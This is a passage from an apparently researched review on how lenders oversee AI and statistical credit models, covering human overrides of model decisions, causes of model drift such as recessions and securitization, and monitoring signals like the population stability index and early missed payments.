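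Chen and colleagues reply in part that the company usually recovers the principal and that their results on soft information, conflicts and fatigue hold among loans with little risk of default. They also assume that borrowers would have accepted the AI's smaller, more expensive loans. This probably favors the AI, since some borrowers would surely have gone to a competitor. The 9% estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and it is weaker evidence than the pattern of when officers did well or badly.

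### Reviewers with nothing to add

In theory, people who know nothing beyond what the model has used should follow it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this by asking 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications. They designed the test so that the specialists' own reading of the file added nothing to the AI's score. Some specialists saw no AI output, some saw the risk score, and some saw only whether the score was above or below a cut-off.

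Specialists with the full score were about 2 percentage points more accurate than those without any AI, but about 10 points less accurate than they could have been if they had used the score perfectly. Replacing the score with a yes or no at a 50% cut-off recovered 4 of those 10 points. Less detail helped because it left specialists less room to misread the score, but they still overrode it too often. This is in tension with research on automation bias, which found that people defer more when a system recommends an action. A yes or no may therefore improve decisions while the model is right but make them worse once the model is wrong.

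In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave 27 bankers at a large German savings bank the final say over an AI's advice on whether to invest in personal loans. Each banker judged 10 loans using the same seven facts as the AI. Their final advice differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and was 3 points less accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With so few bankers, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

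The bank's customers still followed the advice more often when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. They followed it about as often when they were told it came from a banker alone, so they probably did not think combining a banker with AI made the advice more accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to emotional trust. A bank could therefore gain customers' confidence by adding a human reviewer even if the reviewer does not improve the advice.

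One study suggests that people can sometimes find signs of default risk that an algorithm misses in the same data. LendingClub, an American online lending platform, randomly selected some borrowers for human verification after its algorithm had priced their loans. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared these borrowers with others with identical recorded credit profiles, using loans from 2007 to 2020. Human reviewers charged higher rates, and the increases predicted defaults beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted.

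A higher rate can push a borrower into default, which would make any increase look justified. Woo and colleagues used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from the reviewers' ability to spot risk, and concluded that the reviewers had mostly identified real risk. They also think some of the increases were just caution. Reviewers can be right about who is riskier and still charge everyone too much, so the result doesn't show whether the changes improved the pricing.

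### The applicants who never get a loan

Even a lender with perfect records can't score all of its reviewers' overrides, because a rejected applicant never shows whether he would have repaid.

| Model | Reviewer | What the lender finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
| Approve | Decline | Nothing |
| Decline | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
| Decline | Decline | Nothing |

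Suppose a reviewer declines 40 applicants whom the model would have approved for £10,000 each, and the lender earns £600 on a loan that is repaid and loses £6,000 on a default. If 8 of the 40 would have defaulted, the reviewer avoided £48,000 of losses and gave up £19,200 of profit, for a net gain of £28,800. If only 1 would have defaulted, the reviewer cost the lender £17,400. The overrides save money only if at least 4 of the 40 would have defaulted. The lender can't tell from its files whether they did, because the files show 40 refusals and no losses in either case.

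When a reviewer approves someone the model would have declined and the loan goes bad, the lender can identify the loan and the reviewer. An applicant the reviewer declines against the model's advice never gets a loan, so the lender can't see whether they would have repaid. A reviewer who worries about blame therefore has a reason to decline. The missing outcomes also distort the data the lender uses to build its next model.

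Chen and colleagues could not study rejected applicants because Chinese privacy law does not let the company keep their information. If officers approve people mainly when they have heard something encouraging, this gap will make soft information look more useful than it is. The company says its officers rarely reject someone the AI has approved. Liu asks how many they reject, suggesting that a share below 5% would matter little but that 20% to 30% would call for stronger caveats about when officers add value.

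A lender can test whether overrides raise profit without knowing how each rejected applicant would have repaid. It can let the model make the final decision on a random share of applications, allow overrides on the rest, and compare the average profit per application in the two groups. Yang and colleagues, like Dreyfuss and Hoong, instead used old loans with known outcomes. That method gives an answer immediately, but only for people whom some lender had already accepted.

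### How good does a reviewer have to be?

In a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of mistake cost the same, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. That is hard when the model is accurate, as the earlier example of random reversals showed. If the model is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer overrides a share s of its wrong decisions and a share f of its correct ones, the share of overrides that are right is

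e × s / (e × s + (1 − e) × f)

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a reviewer who catches half of all errors.

| Model errors | Correct decisions the reviewer overrides | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| 50 | 1% | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| 150 | 5% | 75 | 42.5 | 117.5 |

The reviewers in the first two rows are equally good at catching errors. One makes the model's decisions worse while the other improves them, solely because the first overrides correct decisions more often. That would explain why Wang and colleagues found gains from a few overrides and harm from many.

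The field studies suggest that f stays low when the reviewer has private information about a borrower whom the model can't see well, as in the trade-credit trial, or spots a visible inconsistency in the model's reasons. A general feeling that one knows better doesn't seem to help. Incentives matter as much as information, since an underwriter who wants to win a deal, or an officer behind on approvals, will override in the direction that benefits them. A lender should probably trust an override more if the reviewer can name the fact behind it and has nothing to gain from the result. The evidence is thinner for overrides based on a different reading of the same file. They helped at LendingClub, but the German bankers' changes made no measurable improvement.

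### What if the model is failing?

The third row of the table has the same overcautious reviewer as the first, but the model's errors have tripled, so he now removes more errors than he adds. A lender that bans overrides because they reduced accuracy in a trial may therefore remove a check that would become useful later. This assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching the new errors as the old ones, which nobody has shown. The trials described so far did not follow a model as it lost accuracy, so they are little evidence of whether people would catch one that was deteriorating.

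The closest evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) studied 179,968 car loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. The chance that a computer rather than a person approved a loan jumped at certain credit scores, so the paper compared loans just above and just below those scores, before and after the pandemic began. Before the pandemic, automated and human-approved loans defaulted at similar rates. After it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

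The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in this sample defaulted within 36 months. Crossing one of the credit-score cutoffs raised the chance of automation by only about 8.5 points, so the calculation multiplies a default gap of roughly 1 point more than tenfold, including any part of the gap that has another cause. A separate comparison gives a more plausible figure. Defaults within 36 months rose 2.6 points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both methods, although those lenders may differ in other ways.

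After the pandemic began, underwriters made smaller and shorter loans than automated models did. Khoei suggests the underwriters realized that government relief had inflated credit scores and that layoffs were coming in some industries. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models. Lenders that used both automated and human approval moved only 2.6% of their loans from automated to human approval, and Khoei thinks they had too few underwriters to move more.

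These underwriters made their own decisions on separate loans, so they did not have to notice that a recommendation was wrong. They could also learn from the news that conditions had changed. A reviewer has a harder job when every file is marked "approve" during a slow decline that the news does not cover.

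## Why do financial models get worse after they are put to use?

A lender fits a model to data on past borrowers. The model becomes less accurate when later borrowers, or the data about them, stop resembling the old ones, even though its formula hasn't changed. This can happen because of the economy or because of the lender's own reliance on the model.

### A different mix or a different risk

A credit model uses data such as income, job, and past payments to predict whether a borrower will default. Input drift is a change in how common different values of these data are, as when a lender enters a region with more self-employed people. Relationship drift is a change in how the likelihood of default depends on these data, as when a recession makes people with the same income and job more likely to default.

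Suppose a model estimates the risk at 2% for salaried applicants and 6% for self-employed applicants, and both figures are right at first. These predictions are the same in every row of this table.

| | Share self-employed | True risk, salaried | True risk, self-employed | Average prediction | Average defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 2% | 6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| New region | 60% | 2% | 6% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
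| Recession | 20% | 3% | 12% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Offsetting changes | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

In the new region the average risk rises by more than half, but each prediction is still right, and so is the price of each loan. In the recession the applicants look the same as before, but both predictions are too low. Relationship drift always makes some predictions wrong, even when the errors cancel out. In the last row the average prediction is correct, but the lender undercharges salaried borrowers and overcharges self-employed ones.

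Input drift is rarely this harmless in practice. The lender may have had few self-employed borrowers to learn from, or the self-employed borrowers in the new region may be farmers while the earlier ones were plumbers, a difference that X doesn't record.

### When someone changes the data, the model or its job

A credit bureau might stop sending the number of missed payments, and the lender's software might read the blank as zero. Every applicant then appears to have a clean record. The model's input data is wrong, even though borrowers haven't changed.

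The meaning of a data field can also change while its name stays the same. In 2020 many lenders let borrowers postpone payments, so a record without missed payments was weaker evidence that someone could pay. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) found relief codes in the input data for 7.2% of loans issued in the first quarter of 2020, compared with about 0.5% of loans issued in 2021.

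What a recorded outcome means can also change. *Comparing two approaches for modelling the loss given default of credit cards* (2026) describes a bank whose write-off rate among defaulted accounts fell considerably during the economic shock of 2020, largely because the bank had granted payment holidays. Models that included economic conditions followed the fall better than a basic one. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats recorded outcomes as proxies whose reliability may change over time, which seems right for a period like 2020.

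Outside vendors can change a model without its users knowing. Zillow, an American property website, updated the algorithm behind its home-value estimates three times in 2019. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) reports that such updates usually come without warning and can change the estimates for most homes within a short period. After two of the updates, Zillow also recalculated its past estimates, so anyone who tested the tool against that published history would have measured how well the new algorithm fitted old prices rather than how accurate the estimates had been when people relied on them.

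Updates meant to improve a model can also cause problems. Neupane and Sharma, consultants at Crisil Integral IQ, warn that frequent recalibration can change how a model's output depends on its inputs, so the original validation may no longer apply.

A model can also fail because a firm uses it for something it was not built to do. The FICO score, the standard American credit score, ranks people by their chance of a missed payment or worse within two years, but lenders use it for mortgages that can last 30 years. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) cites 1993 research showing that the score's ability to predict mortgage defaults falls by about 25% over three to five years. Zillow's home-buying business had a similar problem because it needed to predict prices three to six months ahead, which is harder than estimating what a home is worth today.

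### Lenders see only the loans they make

Lenders usually refit their models to recent loans, which include only the people they approved. Suppose warehouse workers have a bad year and the new model rates them too risky to approve. If their prospects then recover, the lender can't find out, because it has no recent loans to warehouse workers. It would still notice if a group it approves became riskier, because it has recent loans to that group. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes groups that a model keeps rejecting through repeated updates, so that they never enter the training data.

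Few researchers can measure the damage, because doing so requires lending to people the model would decline. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the online lender Monedo, which had approved some loans at random. The paper uses AUC to measure how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

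Estimates of a model's AUC based only on approved loans were typically off by about 0.12. A method that also assigned likely outcomes to rejected applicants was off by about 0.01. Training the model on approved loans alone did less harm than testing it on them, since the best correction to the training raised the AUC only from 0.798 to 0.817.

In their simulations, a model trained only on approved applicants also got slightly better over time because it had more data, but it never caught up with a model that could learn from everyone. So selective data alone may not make a model deteriorate. But such data make it hard for the lender to know how accurate the model is, and keep the model from correcting some errors after conditions change.

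### Borrowers and staff learn what the score rewards

In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a paper on credit scoring in Kenya, a data scientist at a large bank explains that customers had learned that using their accounts more often raised their loan limits. High turnover may once have been a sign of a healthy business. It becomes a weaker sign of whether people can repay once they move the same money in and out to raise their limits, so the model itself has caused relationship drift.

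The bank capped how far such activity could raise a limit, and took 85% of its final score from the credit reference bureau's score and only 15% from its own. That makes the final score harder to manipulate but leaves the bank more dependent on outside data. Learning what raises a score isn't always harmful, since someone who pays off a credit card to get a better score really is a safer borrower.

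*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a theory of models that change behavior and reveal outcomes only for the people they accept. It shows that fitting such a model to the accepted cases can mean optimizing for the wrong goal. In one example, the decision-maker only ever observes one type of applicant with one outcome, so more data of that kind would never reveal a mistake.

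Staff also learn the rules. The car-loan underwriters who approved an unusual number of risky loans just below a limit knew where the limit was. Pay can encourage this. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* found that when officers earned more from making loans, they made more loans, more loans defaulted, and the extra loans lost money. That result is about pay, not gaming a model, but an officer paid by volume has an obvious reason to learn which inputs get an application approved.

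### Subprime loans after lenders stopped asking

A model's accuracy can depend on information it never uses. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical credit scores and down payments, and 12 of them would default. A loan officer interviews them all, spots 8 of the 12 and turns them away. Of the 92 who get loans, 4 default, so a model fitted to these loans will estimate a 4.3% default risk for such borrowers. If the lender then stops the interviews, all 100 get loans and 12% default, even though the model's inputs have not changed.

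Rajan, Seru and Vig argue that this happened to American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. The share of these loans that lenders sold to investors, a practice called securitization, rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors could check a credit score but not a loan officer's impression of whether someone's job was safe, so they paid the same for any two loans with the same recorded data. Lenders then had little reason to pay for interviews.

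Interest rates changed as this account predicts. In 1997, credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained about 3% of the variation in rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were using much less other information.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within 24 months on later loans. For loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6% would default, and 13.9% did. The average error grew from 7.8 percentage points for those loans to 14.7 for 2005 loans and 25.5 for 2006 loans. Refitting the model every year reduced the error, but it was still 8.3 points for 2005 and 15.1 for 2006.

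The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom an interview should matter most. From 2003 they were also larger for loans with little documentation of income. As a check, the researchers fitted a model to poorly documented loans from 1997 and 1998 and tested it on those from 1999, before securitization had risen far, and the average error was close to zero. In the published version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) add that lenders had an incentive to pick loans that looked good on the reported measures even when other facts suggested a worse borrower.

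Falling house prices also caused defaults. When the researchers added each state's actual house-price changes over the next two years to the model, which no lender could have known, about half the error remained. Loans made by 2004 had defaulted more than predicted, even though national house prices didn't fall in the loans' first two years.

The average subprime borrower's credit score rose from 611 to 636 between 1997 and 2006, which would have reassured an overseer who watched only credit scores. But there were visible signs of trouble, as down payments shrank and the share of poorly documented loans rose from about 25% to 45%.

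Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, argue that securitization can't be the whole explanation, because mortgage models also failed after 2008, when this kind of securitization had almost disappeared. They attribute the failures to changes in how borrower data relate to later changes in prices, jobs and interest rates. Loans made in 2007 with no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those with large down payments, but for 2016 loans the difference was less than 1 point. A borrower with no equity who loses a job can sell the home and repay the loan if prices have risen, but not if they have fallen. Both accounts can be true, because securitization can add to a weakness that mortgage models already have.

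Banks also seem to learn less about borrowers when times are good. Howes and Weitzner (2025), in *Bank Information Production Over the Business Cycle*, studied large American banks' own default estimates for business loans, which combine data with softer information. The AUC, which measures how well the estimates rank loans by risk, was 0.724 for new loans when local unemployment was high and 0.681 when it was low. It was also lower where house prices were rising fast. The difference between good and bad times was greatest for the largest loans, which suggests that banks put in more effort when they had more to lose. The ranking can therefore get worse in a boom, when few loans default and people are less likely to be looking for problems.

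### Do wrong estimates feed on themselves?

An estimate of a home's value can influence its price, and that price then becomes data for the next estimate. Fu, Jin and Liu measured this loop using data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from 2019 to 2021. To separate the estimate's influence from real differences in value, they used the sudden changes in estimates caused by Zillow's algorithm updates.

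A 1% higher Zillow estimate before a home went on sale led to a 0.73% higher asking price. With the asking price held fixed, a 1% higher estimate led to a 0.08% higher sale price. Zillow then used both prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones.

These effects are large, but each is less than one, so an error shrinks with each round instead of spiralling. If a share k of an error survives each round, kⁿ of it is left after n rounds. Even if k were as high as 0.73, a 10% error would fall to about 2% after five rounds. Zillow also averages many comparable homes, which lets high and low errors cancel.

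Fu and colleagues used the start of the pandemic as a real-world test, when prices jumped in some postal districts and dropped in others. The gaps caused by these temporary disturbances disappeared within a few months. The study is good evidence against lasting spirals in those three cities. It is less reassuring about an error that affects every home in the same direction, because averaging can't remove it.

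### Why do trading signals stop paying?

Suppose a trading model identifies a share priced at £100 that is worth £102. One small fund can buy at about £100 and make £1.70 a share after trading costs of £0.30. If ten funds use similar signals, their buying may push the price to £101.50 before most of them have finished, and shares bought at that price make only £0.20 each after costs. The model's estimate is still correct, because the share reaches £102, but trading on it is now much less profitable.

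Returns on 97 published stock signals fell by about 58% after publication, according to a 2016 study by McLean and Pontiff cited in *Not All Factors Crowd Equally* (Lee, 2025). The actual drop may be larger, since *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) found that investors who followed such signals in real time after publication would have earned, on average, close to zero beyond the normal reward for risk.

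Crowding is probably only one of the reasons. LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade* summarizes 2024 research by Brogaard and colleagues that links 61% of the decline in 204 signals to shares becoming easier to trade, and a smaller part to publication. But easier trading also makes it cheaper for more funds to compete, so its effect is hard to separate from that of crowding.

A crowded signal can also fail suddenly if one fund has to sell quickly and pushes prices against the others. In August 2007 this seems to have spread losses across funds that used borrowed money and similar strategies. Lee found that crowding predicted average returns poorly but did predict crashes for some signals. Crowded strategies that bet on price reversals were 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely to crash, while crowded strategies that follow price trends were less likely to crash.

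Investors still disagree about the role of crowding in recent losses. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) finds it plausible that funds leaving crowded positions contributed to losses in June and July 2025. Acadian Asset Management's *Misplaced Anxiety?* (2026) argues that recent losses came from shared exposure to market themes rather than crowding of the 2007 kind. Acadian runs quantitative strategies itself, so it has an interest in reassuring its clients.

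AI has not obviously made crowding worse so far. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an average correlation of 0.021 between the returns of AI-driven funds, compared with 0.124 for other funds. But AI-driven funds were only about 2.7% of the hedge funds studied in 2023, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if most funds used similar AI.

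### How quickly have models got worse?

The most complete measurements come from Kiefer and Mayock, who used millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults within 24 months among the loans from each of the other years. The table shows some of the results for logistic regression.

| Model fitted to | Tested on | Predicted defaults, home purchases | Predicted defaults, refinancing |
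|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 loans | 2007 loans | 37% too low | 52% too low |
| 2006 loans, with later economic conditions known | 2007 loans | 12% too low | 32% too low |
| 2007 loans | 2006 loans | 47% too high | 113% too high |

In calmer years the models stayed accurate for much longer. For home purchases, predictions from a model fitted to 2012 loans were 5% too high for 2013 and 20% too low for 2016. That four-year-old model was more accurate than a one-year-old model in 2007, so a model's age is a poor guide to its accuracy. Machine learning didn't solve the problem, as random forests usually did worse than logistic regression when both were given the actual later economic conditions.

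These figures measure calibration, and rank ordering may deteriorate less. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) tested three default models on later borrowers. All three ranked these borrowers somewhat less well than borrowers from the original period, but the model that ranked the original borrowers best also ranked the later ones best.

Recorded defaults during the pandemic did not repeat the pattern of 2007. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* reports a default rate of 0.68% for loans made in 2020 and 1.00% for those made in 2021, compared with 0.83% to 0.89% in the years used to develop the models. An overseer watching that rate would have had little reason to worry, although automated approvals of car loans did much worse than human ones after the pandemic began.

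Fraud models may deteriorate faster, since criminals change their methods on purpose. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. F1 combines the share of frauds the detector catches with the share of its alerts that are right. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher than the original but also declined. The sharpest fall came as fraud dropped from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases. Rarer fraud lowers F1 even if the detector tells fraud from honest transactions as well as before, so some of the decline may not be deterioration.

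### Sudden and slow causes

Detecting a cause of deterioration before it leads to losses depends largely on how fast it acts and whether it changes the model's inputs. The speeds below are typical.

| Cause | Usual speed | What changes before losses appear |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or redefined data feed | Overnight | Inputs |
| Vendor's update | Overnight | Outputs, even for identical inputs |
| New market | Weeks or months | Inputs |
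| Recession | Months | Perhaps nothing in the applications |
| Borrowers learning the score | Months or years | Inputs, which seem to improve |
| Lenders gathering less information | Years | Little that the model records |
| Crowding of a trading signal | Years, then sometimes days | The signal's profit |

Sudden changes are easier to see because there is a clear before and after. A slow change can go unnoticed in every monthly comparison. If a group's default rate rises by 0.1 points a month from 3%, no single month looks alarming, but the rate is 5.4% after two years. A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes may not show in the inputs. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) changed only the outcomes in a set of LendingClub loans. Every measure based on the model's inputs and scores stayed exactly the same,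 because those measures don't use outcomes.

Refitting a model more often can't fully solve this, because lenders have to wait to see how loans turn out. Kiefer and Mayock's model of 2006 loans used 24 months of repayments, so a lender could not have finished it until the end of 2008, too late to use it on any loan made in 2007. At the start of 2007, the newest loans with a full 24-month record dated from the start of 2005. A real lender's model would therefore have been more out of date than the one-year gap in their test suggests.

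## Which signals of a weakening model appear before the losses?

Several signals can appear months before a weakening credit model causes visible losses, but the earliest are the weakest evidence. Checks on incoming data take a day and can't show whether the model is still accurate. Missed payments on new loans take about three months to appear and are much better evidence of whether it is. The 12-month default rate is more reliable still, but a lender that waits for it will have made another year of loans.

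### Is the data still arriving properly?

A lender can count the blanks, zeros and impossible values in each of the model's inputs, check how old the data is, and compare the results with a normal day. In the earlier example, where missing credit bureau data was read as zeros, the share of applicants with a clean record might jump from 70% to 100% overnight, and a simple count would show the jump the same day.

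The size of a data fault is a poor guide to the harm it does. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that a fault that empties a group of columns might have little effect on a model, while slightly out-of-date values in another column might do serious damage. A lender can estimate the harm by introducing the same fault into data on old loans with known outcomes and running the model again, and the repair can wait if accuracy barely falls.

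These checks miss data that looks normal but means something new, such as a clean payment record during a payment holiday. They also produce false alarms when the lender redesigns its application form.

### How different are today's applicants?

Lenders also compare current applicants with the people whose data they used to build the model. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides the model's scores into bands, finds the share of applicants in each band then and now, and calculates

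PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the bands and ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its share hasn't changed and a positive amount if it has, so rises and falls can't cancel out.

| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
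| 3 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| 4 | 20% | 13% | 0.030 |
| 5 (safest) | 10% | 7% | 0.011 |

The total PSI is about 0.13, and more than half of it comes from the riskiest band, which doubled. By the usual cut-offs, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change.

These cut-offs have little justification. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a rule of thumb by Lewis that ignores the number of applicants and bands, although the index depends on both. With 100 applicants spread over ten bands, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.09. If a band is empty in one of the two periods, the index is infinite.

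Other measures can lead to a different conclusion. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose one that equals 0.14 for the example above, which exceeds their threshold of 0.1 for a practically significant change, even though the shift is "small" under another rule. They also suggest adding up the smaller of the two shares in each band to get the proportion of the two populations that overlaps. This proportion is 85% in the example and is easier to explain to a manager.

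A bigger problem is that the PSI doesn't measure accuracy. In the earlier example, when the self-employed share of applicants rises from 20% to 60% in a new region, the PSI is 0.72, nearly three times the upper cut-off, but every prediction is still right. In the recession from the same example, the predictions are far too low, but the PSI is 0 because the mix of applicants doesn't change.

Two inputs can also shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged, so a lender should calculate the index for each input as well as for the score. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, only one input shifts. A new credit provider looks up everyone's record for a marketing campaign, so every applicant has one more recent credit enquiry. The applicants are no riskier than before, but a model that treats enquiries as a bad sign will now overestimate their risk. A lender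 should therefore want an alarm in this case, although Du Pisanie and colleagues consider the shift harmless.

The index can also stay high for years. Solozobov fitted a model to LendingClub's 2008 loans and monitored it through 2018 without refitting it. The index for the model's inputs was above 0.50 in every year, and from 2011 his combined alert stayed at "critical". An overseer can't use an alert that is always on to decide when to act. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, but Solozobov doesn't report how accurate the model was, so it isn't clear whether the alert was justified.

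Tests outside finance are discouraging too. On eight public datasets, *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) found that the PSI easily detected changes in the data but gave too many false alarms and failed to detect when models became less accurate. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model in a mental-health setting. The share of the model's positive predictions that were right fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without outcomes gave a reliable alarm. Some alerts appeared, but with 22 inputs to test at each step, alerts also appeared by chance before anything had changed.

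### Disagreement with a second model

A challenger model scores the same applicants as the model in use, but the lender doesn't act on its output and only tracks how often the two models would lead to different decisions. If they differ on 40 applications in 1,000 at first and on 90 six months later, something has changed, and examining those 90 applications can help show what. Solozobov describes a version of this at the payments company Adyen, which runs "ghost" models in the background to detect when they diverge.

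Comparing two models works as an early warning only if they can go wrong in different ways. Two models that a lender built from the same loans and credit bureau data may fail together and keep agreeing.

Disagreement between two fixed models can't reveal relationship drift while the inputs look stable, although Solozobov suggests disagreement could do so. The models' outputs depend only on the inputs, so if the applicants look the same as before, the models will disagree exactly as often as before, however many borrowers default.

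A challenger model can reveal relationship drift only if it is trained on newer outcomes. A lender could refit it every quarter using early missed payments. If warehouse workers start missing payments more often, the challenger's estimate of their risk might rise from 3% to 5% while the older model's stays at 3%.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that uses disagreement to separate harmful changes from harmless ones without outcome data and, under certain assumptions, limits false alarms. Its tests used artificial, image and health data rather than loan data, and its detection rates varied from run to run, so it needs careful tuning.

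The most likely cause of a false alarm is a change to the challenger model. When the lender refits it, its disagreement with the model in use can jump even though the model in use is no worse. The refitted challenger may be the one that is wrong.

### Can a lender estimate accuracy before the outcomes arrive?

Overseers can use a model's own probabilities to estimate how many mistakes it should be making. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a probability of default (PD) below 8%. Of 1,000 applicants, 700 have a PD of 2%, 200 have 6% and 100 have 12%. The lender approves 900 people and should expect 14 + 12 = 26 of them to default. Among the 100 it declines, it should expect 12 defaulters and 88 people who would have repaid. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the general formulas, which also apply to loans. When the mix of applicants changes, the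 lender can recalculate the expected errors the same day.

The estimate is accurate only if the PDs are. If a recession doubles everyone's true risk, the calculation still gives 26 defaults, but 52 of the approved borrowers default. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that, in general, nobody can accurately estimate how far a model's performance has fallen without either outcomes or extra assumptions.

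A wrong assumption can be worse than no assumption. Leest and colleagues tested two methods on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. The data isn't financial, but the problem is the same.

- Reweighting uses past customers with known outcomes and gives more weight to those who resemble current customers. It assumes that customers with the same data still behave in the same way.
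- Matching pairs each current customer with a past one and borrows the past outcome. It assumes that the records have changed but the people haven't.

The table shows the average error when each method estimated the model's F1 score, the measure described earlier for fraud detectors.

| What the researchers changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
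| A fault set half the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when customers really had become less active. When a data fault only made them look less active, its error was nearly twice that of assuming nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change on old data with known outcomes, which generally improved the estimates in their tests. The method requires the firm to know which of its data feeds have broken, so these estimates depend on good data checks.

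Other recent tools rely on assumptions that lenders would struggle to meet. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents a tool for medical imaging that did best in most of the situations tested. For the best results, its users should confirm that the population hasn't changed, but lenders usually want an estimate precisely because their applicants have changed.

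Lenders also lack outcomes for the people they declined. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) address this problem and changing inputs together. On hospital records, their estimates were closer to the truth than those of methods that addressed only one of the two. But they assume that past decisions depended only on recorded data, which isn't true at a lender whose loan officers turned people away after an interview.

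### Early missed payments

Missed payments are the earliest signal based on borrowers' behavior rather than their applications, so they can reveal relationship drift, which input checks can't. The lender groups loans into cohorts by when it made them and compares the cohorts at the same age. In this made-up example, the lender is reviewing the previous year's loans at the end of March.

| Loans made in | At least 30 days late after 3 months | At least 30 days late after 6 months | Defaulted within 12 months |
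|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| April–June | 1.0% | 2.1% | Not yet known |
| July–September | 1.5% | 3.1% | Not yet known |
| October–December | 1.6% | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Something seems to have gone wrong in the summer. The lender could have seen the 1.5% at the end of December, nine months before the full 12-month default rate for those loans will be available.

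Comparing loans of the same age matters because new loans have had little time to go bad. Suppose a lender has 10,000 older loans, of which 4% are late, and makes 10,000 new ones, of which 1% are already late. Its overall late rate falls from 4% to 2.5%, which looks like an improvement even if only 0.5% of the older loans were late at the same age.

Looking only at finished loans can also mislead. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaMIR*, a collection of public credit datasets, that the newest loans in such data over-represent early defaults and early repayments. Suppose that of 1,000 three-year loans made a year ago, 20 have defaulted, 80 have been repaid early and 900 are still running. Defaults make up 20% of the finished loans but only 2% of all the loans made.

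Early missed payments can increase even when the model hasn't weakened. If the lender chose to accept riskier applicants, the model may have predicted the increase, so the lender should compare each cohort's missed payments with the model's predictions for that cohort. A failed direct-debit run can make good borrowers look late. Some people who never make a payment are fraudsters, and a default model may not cover fraud. But payment holidays hide borrowers who are in trouble. The signal also misses people who pay for six months and then can't, for example because a low introductory rate has ended.

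### When the average looks fine

As outcomes arrive, the lender needs to check both calibration, by comparing predicted and actual default rates in each score band, and rank ordering, by calculating the AUC. Suppose three bands of equal size have predicted default rates of 1%, 3% and 8%. If the actual rates are 2%, 6% and 16%, the model ranks borrowers as well as before, but the lender is charging for only half the risk. If the actual rates are 5%, 4% and 3%, the average prediction of 4% is correct, but the ranking is reversed.

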